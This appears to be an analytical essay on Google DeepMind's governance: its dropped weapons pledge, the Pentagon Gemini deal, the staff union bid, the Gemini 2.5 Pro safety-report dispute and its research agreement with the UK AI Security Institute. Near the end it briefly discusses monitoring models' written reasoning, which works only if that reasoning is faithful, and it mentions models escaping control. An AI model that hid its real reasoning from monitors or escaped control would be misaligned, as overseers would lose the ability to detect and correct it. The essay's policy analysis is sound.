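In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles the pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It had made the pledge in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several people resigned, and pressure from staff eventually led Google to give up the contract.

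Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the revision in a blog post at the time. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, so companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google's 2026 progress report describes the change more blandly, as reflecting the company's "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". The revision still commits Google to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

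The argument about democracies is a serious reason to do some military work, because an elected government has a better claim to decide how to defend a country than a committee at a technology company. The argument is a weaker reason to drop the surveillance pledge, because the pledge ruled out only surveillance that violates international norms, and a democracy should not need that kind of surveillance.

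The revision also affected the RSC, which compares projects with the AI Principles. The principles no longer forbid weapons projects, so a reviewer who objects to one has to argue that it breaks international law or that its risks outweigh its benefits, which leaves much more room for disagreement. Google does not appear to have said whether the ban on weapons work in DeepMind's own Operating Principles still applies.

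In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Critics told reporters that this could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, with few enforceable limits. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, so Google had reason to expect that refusing would be expensive.

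The agreement also makes Ibrahim's 2024 reply harder to rely on. She had pointed to Google's terms as a limit on what customers could do. A customer with permission for any lawful purpose appears to be limited only by the law, which may allow uses that Google's ordinary policy forbids.

More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the agreement. In early May, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people. The CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid, but it did not say how many members that was. Staff as a whole had not voted. Google DeepMind described the request as a standard process at a very early stage and said it had always valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

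The staff behind the bid want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the 2018 pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that a union might win employees a say in the ethics review or in deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board. The request for an independent body repeats the third demand of the 2024 letter and resembles what DeepMind's leaders wanted after the sale to Google. Employees could use an individual right to refuse without a committee's agreement, and if enough specialists did so, a project could become hard to staff.

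Ibrahim does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2025 revision or the Pentagon agreement, and she has not publicly withdrawn what she said in June 2024. Her silence may reflect her job more than her opinion, since executives rarely criticise their employer's contracts in public. But she spoke for the laboratory in 2024, and employees who relied on what she said have good reason to ask her whether it still holds.

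### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

The AI responsibility team's transfer to global affairs in 2026 raised a different problem for internal review. Reviewers depend on tests and research done by others, and some of those people were leaving the laboratory.

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after reading the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Staff already knew that some teams would leave DeepMind for corporate Google. They had learned this at a company meeting on 6 August, the day after Hassabis stepped down as chief executive (Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). One engineer told Fortune that the change of leadership was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" towards less independence.

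Blueprint for Free Speech reports that members of the responsibility team, besides losing contact with Gemini's developers, worried about the independence of their research. Global affairs, Google's lobbying arm, has an interest in persuading governments that the company's models are safe. A researcher there who finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be reporting it to the people who have to defend the company in public.

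Google DeepMind, however, already has a group outside the development team run its assurance evaluations, because people who build a model are poor judges of it. Testers in another division are further from the pressure to launch Gemini on time. Google replies that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models. That could prove right if the testers keep full access to unreleased models and can take their findings straight to the people who approve releases, but Google has not publicly promised either.

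Google's own earlier reasoning supports the staff. In April 2024 it moved responsible AI teams in the opposite direction, from its research division into DeepMind. Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that it wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". If being close to the developers helped those teams in 2024, Google should explain how the team it moved out in 2026 will manage without it.

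## Preparing for severe risks and working with governments

The responsibility team tested for attacks that could kill large numbers of people. Ibrahim also takes seriously the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2023 she signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Legg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it.

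### "Not zero"

In August 2026 Royle asked Ibrahim how likely human extinction was. "It's not zero," she said, adding that anything beyond that would be a guess. She attributed this answer to being an engineer. She still thought it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", which covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Other prominent people do give numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, puts the odds of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. Amodei sees a 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly". The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Hinton's has a time limit and concerns extinction, while Amodei's phrase could include disasters that most people survive.

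There are good reasons to refuse to give a percentage. There are no past cases of advanced AI destroying a civilisation from which to calculate the risk, so any figure rests on judgement, and a percentage makes it look like a measurement. Ibrahim is also not an AI researcher, and newspapers would report a number from her as Google DeepMind's own. Another reason is implicit in her remark to Royle that if people do nothing to reduce the risk, "we're ending up exactly where we don't want to go". If the danger depends on what people do, a single percentage hides an assumption about how hard they will try to reduce it.

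But "not zero" is too vague to guide decisions. With about eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. Both chances are "not zero", but no sensible government would spend the same amount on each. Google DeepMind's decisions about which models to build and release also depend on some view of how large the danger is, and outsiders can't examine that view if its executives never state it.

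Ibrahim's signature is more informative than her answer. The chance that an asteroid will end humanity is not zero either, but few people would rank it beside nuclear war. By signing, she implied that the risk from AI is large enough, or neglected enough, to rank there. She could say this without inventing a precise figure. For example, she could give a wide range or name the safeguards she thinks would reduce the risk most.

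She is just as unwilling to endorse confident forecasts of abundance. Elon Musk told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036", because robots will make goods so cheap. Jeff Bezos expects millions of people to be living in space by 2045. Ibrahim told Royle that she doesn't think anyone can predict "what a future state looks like". Her refusal to endorse a prediction that would flatter her industry suggests that her answer on extinction wasn't just an attempt to avoid a bad headline.

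### What AI readiness means

Ibrahim doubts that the future can be predicted, but her job now requires her to anticipate what AI will be able to do. She approaches this by thinking about "how we get to a future versus what the future is". A company can prepare for several possible AI abilities without predicting which will arrive first.

TIME reports that Ibrahim has to anticipate new AI abilities and make sure that, when they appear, her teams have studied the consequences and are ready to test models and help set policies. Her partners outside Google include scientists, economists and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

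Readiness means helping people prepare for a model's risks, which is different from making the model safer or regulating it. Suppose a company expects its next model to be very good at finding security flaws in common software. Its engineers can train the model to refuse attackers, and a legislature can require tests before release. Readiness work would mean warning hospitals and software maintainers early enough for them to repair their systems. The repairs would protect them even if a rival released a similar model with no safeguards. But readiness work doesn't oblige anyone to act, so the company could still release its model before the hospitals have finished their repairs.

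Ibrahim's prediction that every AI company will someday have a chief AI readiness officer has some merit, because product teams are busy with the next launch and a company that expects a dangerous ability knows about it before any government does. But the officer's powers matter more than the title. An officer who could delay a release because the outside world was unprepared would be a check on the company, and Google has not publicly given Ibrahim that power. She also told TIME that the company needs to keep the trust it has worked to build. That aim is reasonable for an executive, but it may make alarming forecasts harder to publish, so governments would benefit from having their own forecasters.

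A deeper objection is that preparing for AI means everyone else has to adapt to a speed that AI companies choose. "We're never going to have as much time to prepare as now," Ibrahim told TIME, given how fast the technology is developing. She is right that preparation should start early, but Google is one of the companies that set the speed. In February 2026, she and two colleagues wrote similarly that "AI's global impact is inevitable, but its success is not" (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli (2026), in *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education*). Yet her co-author Hassabis had told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe.

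Ibrahim could answer that if Google slowed down alone, its rivals would carry on and society would gain little time. She could add that preparation helps at any speed. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason for companies not to slow down together, and the first is a reason to do so. In 2026, people inside and outside the industry called for a slower pace, but Ibrahim does not appear to have said publicly whether she agrees. Her view would be useful because her teams study whether institutions can keep up.

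### Advice to governments

Ibrahim dealt with governments well before she took her new title. A speaker biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference, lists her as a member of the UK's AI Council, which advised the British government on AI. The biography calls her employer Google DeepMind, so it was written after the April 2023 merger. There seems to be no public account of what she told ministers. The government got advice from someone who knew how a leading laboratory worked, but she also had an interest in the rules her employer would have to follow.

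Her fullest public statement on policy is an interview, Google's *What's Driving Optimism around AI in 2024* (February 2024). She gave it jointly with Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation. Ibrahim wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to share the work of governing AI. She hoped that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the new safety institutes would develop better ways to test models. She also wanted international agreement on standards for developing AI responsibly and for using it on large problems.

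Her most specific proposal was that policymakers should bring in professions early, so that teachers or doctors help decide how their own fields use AI, and that they should also invite groups that are usually absent and pay them to contribute. Payment matters because a small charity can't spare staff for months of consultation, while Google can send a whole policy team.

Givens asked the harder question of what the law should require, and whether the developer, the business deploying the AI or the user should be liable when it does harm. Ibrahim replied that nobody can manage the risks alone and that governments, industry and civil society must keep working together. She welcomed more discussion of the EU's AI Act but didn't name a legal duty she wanted Google to have. A company can support cooperation without giving up much. Support for a particular duty, such as letting a government test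 a model before release, would reveal more about how much outside control she would accept.

A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, she had said she was "more optimistic" about AI than she had been a year before or when she joined DeepMind in 2018. This was partly because developers had begun in 2023 to work much more with each other and with governments on risk, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim*. She also thought it would be easier to teach young users an ethical framework for AI than to teach it to people who went digital through the internet and social media.

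She has tried to act on that belief. Experience AI, a programme that Google DeepMind runs with the Raspberry Pi Foundation, gives teachers lesson plans about how AI works. In 2024 Ibrahim hoped it would reach more than 100,000 people aged 11 to 14. Two years later the company said it had reached up to 300,000 students and 8,000 teachers in India alone. Those figures don't measure what people learned, but the programme does prepare people who would otherwise encounter AI with no explanation of it.

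Her work with the Indian government is harder to classify. The February 2026 post announced a partnership there under the company's National Partnerships for AI programme, which already covered the US and the UK. India's national research foundation would help scientists use Google's models, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic mutations. The company would work with a network of school laboratories that serves 11 million students to build a Gemini assistant based on the national curriculum. A textbook publisher would use Gemini to make two million books interactive.

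Ibrahim and her co-authors write that international cooperation is needed to "prepare society for a future with AI", but most of what they announce is wider use of Google's products. That may do a lot of good, and people learn about a technology by using it. But it does little to prepare a country for a biological attack or a model that escapes control, and Google has a commercial reason to describe adoption of its products as preparation.

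### The four AI summits

Governments have held a series of international AI summits since 2023. Public accounts do not list Ibrahim as a speaker at any of the first four, though she may have attended some without speaking.

The UK held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In her interview with Givens three months later, Ibrahim praised the organisers for including bodies such as the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and said she was delighted that South Korea and France would hold the next two summits. She did not say that she had attended the first, and the biographies on the same page mention that Givens was a delegate but mention no such role for Ibrahim. No public source appears to show that Ibrahim attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where Google made the safety pledge that British politicians later accused it of breaking.

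Google's chief executive gave the company's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Pichai (2025), in *The AI Action Summit*). Hassabis, who also attended, told Axios that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder to reach. He gave a keynote at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). Ibrahim's contribution was the post about India, published the day before, in which she and her co-authors praised the country for convening the summit.

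She has spoken more often at conferences and universities, including the London School of Economics in June 2025 (LSE's *Visions for the future with Lila Ibrahim* (2025)). This fits a division of labour in which the chief executives address heads of state and Ibrahim manages the relationships. It also means she has given no summit speech that commits Google to anything.

### The Seoul pledge and Gemini 2.5 Pro

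In Seoul, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them, report publicly on the models' abilities and risks, and explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in the assessment.

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 put these promises to the test. The main events were:

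- **25 March:** Google released the model as "experimental", without a safety report. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions.
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model left the experimental stage.
- **9 April:** Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American institute had tested the model.
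- **16 April:** Google published a model card, a document describing how it built and tested the model, 22 days after the release. The section on safety was brief.
- **28 April:** A fuller, 17-page version reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google said outsiders had tested the model but did not name them.
- **29 August:** Sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its pledge, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI.

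The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested its models.

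Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson said its models go through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The company also told TIME that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) only after the release on 25 March. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

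PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes two promises, and whether Google broke its word depends on which one is considered. One requires companies to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it tested the model beforehand, and the wording lets Google decide when outside tests are appropriate. The promise also sets no deadline for publishing results, so PauseAI accuses Google only of violating its spirit.

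The case is much stronger on the promise to explain how governments are involved. Journalists asked in April, and Google said nothing about the British institute's role until late August, after publishing several documents about the model. Five months is a long time to withhold a fact that Google could have stated in one sentence. This promise has no deadline either, but a government or a user needs the answer while deciding whether to trust the model.

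Google's defence that the model was experimental is weak. A company can reasonably test an unfinished model on a few thousand volunteers before it writes a full report. But once hundreds of millions of people can use the model, calling it experimental does not limit the harm it could do. The signatories' definition of deployment would close this gap, though it would not cover dangers that arise while only the company's staff are using a model.

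The late handover to the institute may matter more than the late paperwork. Government testers who receive a model after its release can't influence the decision to release it. They can still find faults for Google to fix, but only after the public has been exposed to them. Giving testers the model late is hard to reconcile with Ibrahim's view that safety can't be an afterthought. The sources don't show what part she had in the decision, and the replies came from unnamed spokespeople. But she was overseeing responsibility, frontier safety and external engagement that year, so the decision fell within her remit.

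Other AI companies were also slow to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 when the letter came out. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the campaign had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London. He wants binding rules, and the other companies' behaviour supports his case, because a firm that publishes late under a voluntary pledge faces only criticism.

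### The agreement with the AI Security Institute

On 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK AI Security Institute. The company had let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023, and the new agreement adds joint research, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The company will share models, data and ideas that it does not make public, and the two will publish some of their findings together.

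Their research covers three subjects:

- **Monitoring a model's reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can read these steps for signs of a harmful plan, but the method works only as long as the written steps reflect what the model is really doing.
- **Effects on users' wellbeing.** A model can follow its instructions correctly and still be bad for the person using it, for example by encouraging dependence. Isaac and Larter call this "socioaffective misalignment".
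- **Effects on the economy.** Researchers will simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity. The results should help to predict how AI will change employment.

The work on wellbeing and employment is close to what Ibrahim calls readiness, because it studies AI's effects on people before they become widespread. She started her new job the following month, but she did not write the announcement, and Isaac and Larter do not mention her. It is also unclear who now researches wellbeing, since the responsibility team, which studied chatbots' effects on users, has moved to global affairs.

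The agreement only partly meets the parliamentarians' demands. Isaac and Larter name the same three outside testers and say that they worked on Gemini 3, the company's newest model at the time, so Google had become more open about who tests its models. But they do not promise to give the institute each new model before its public release, and they set no timetable for safety reports.
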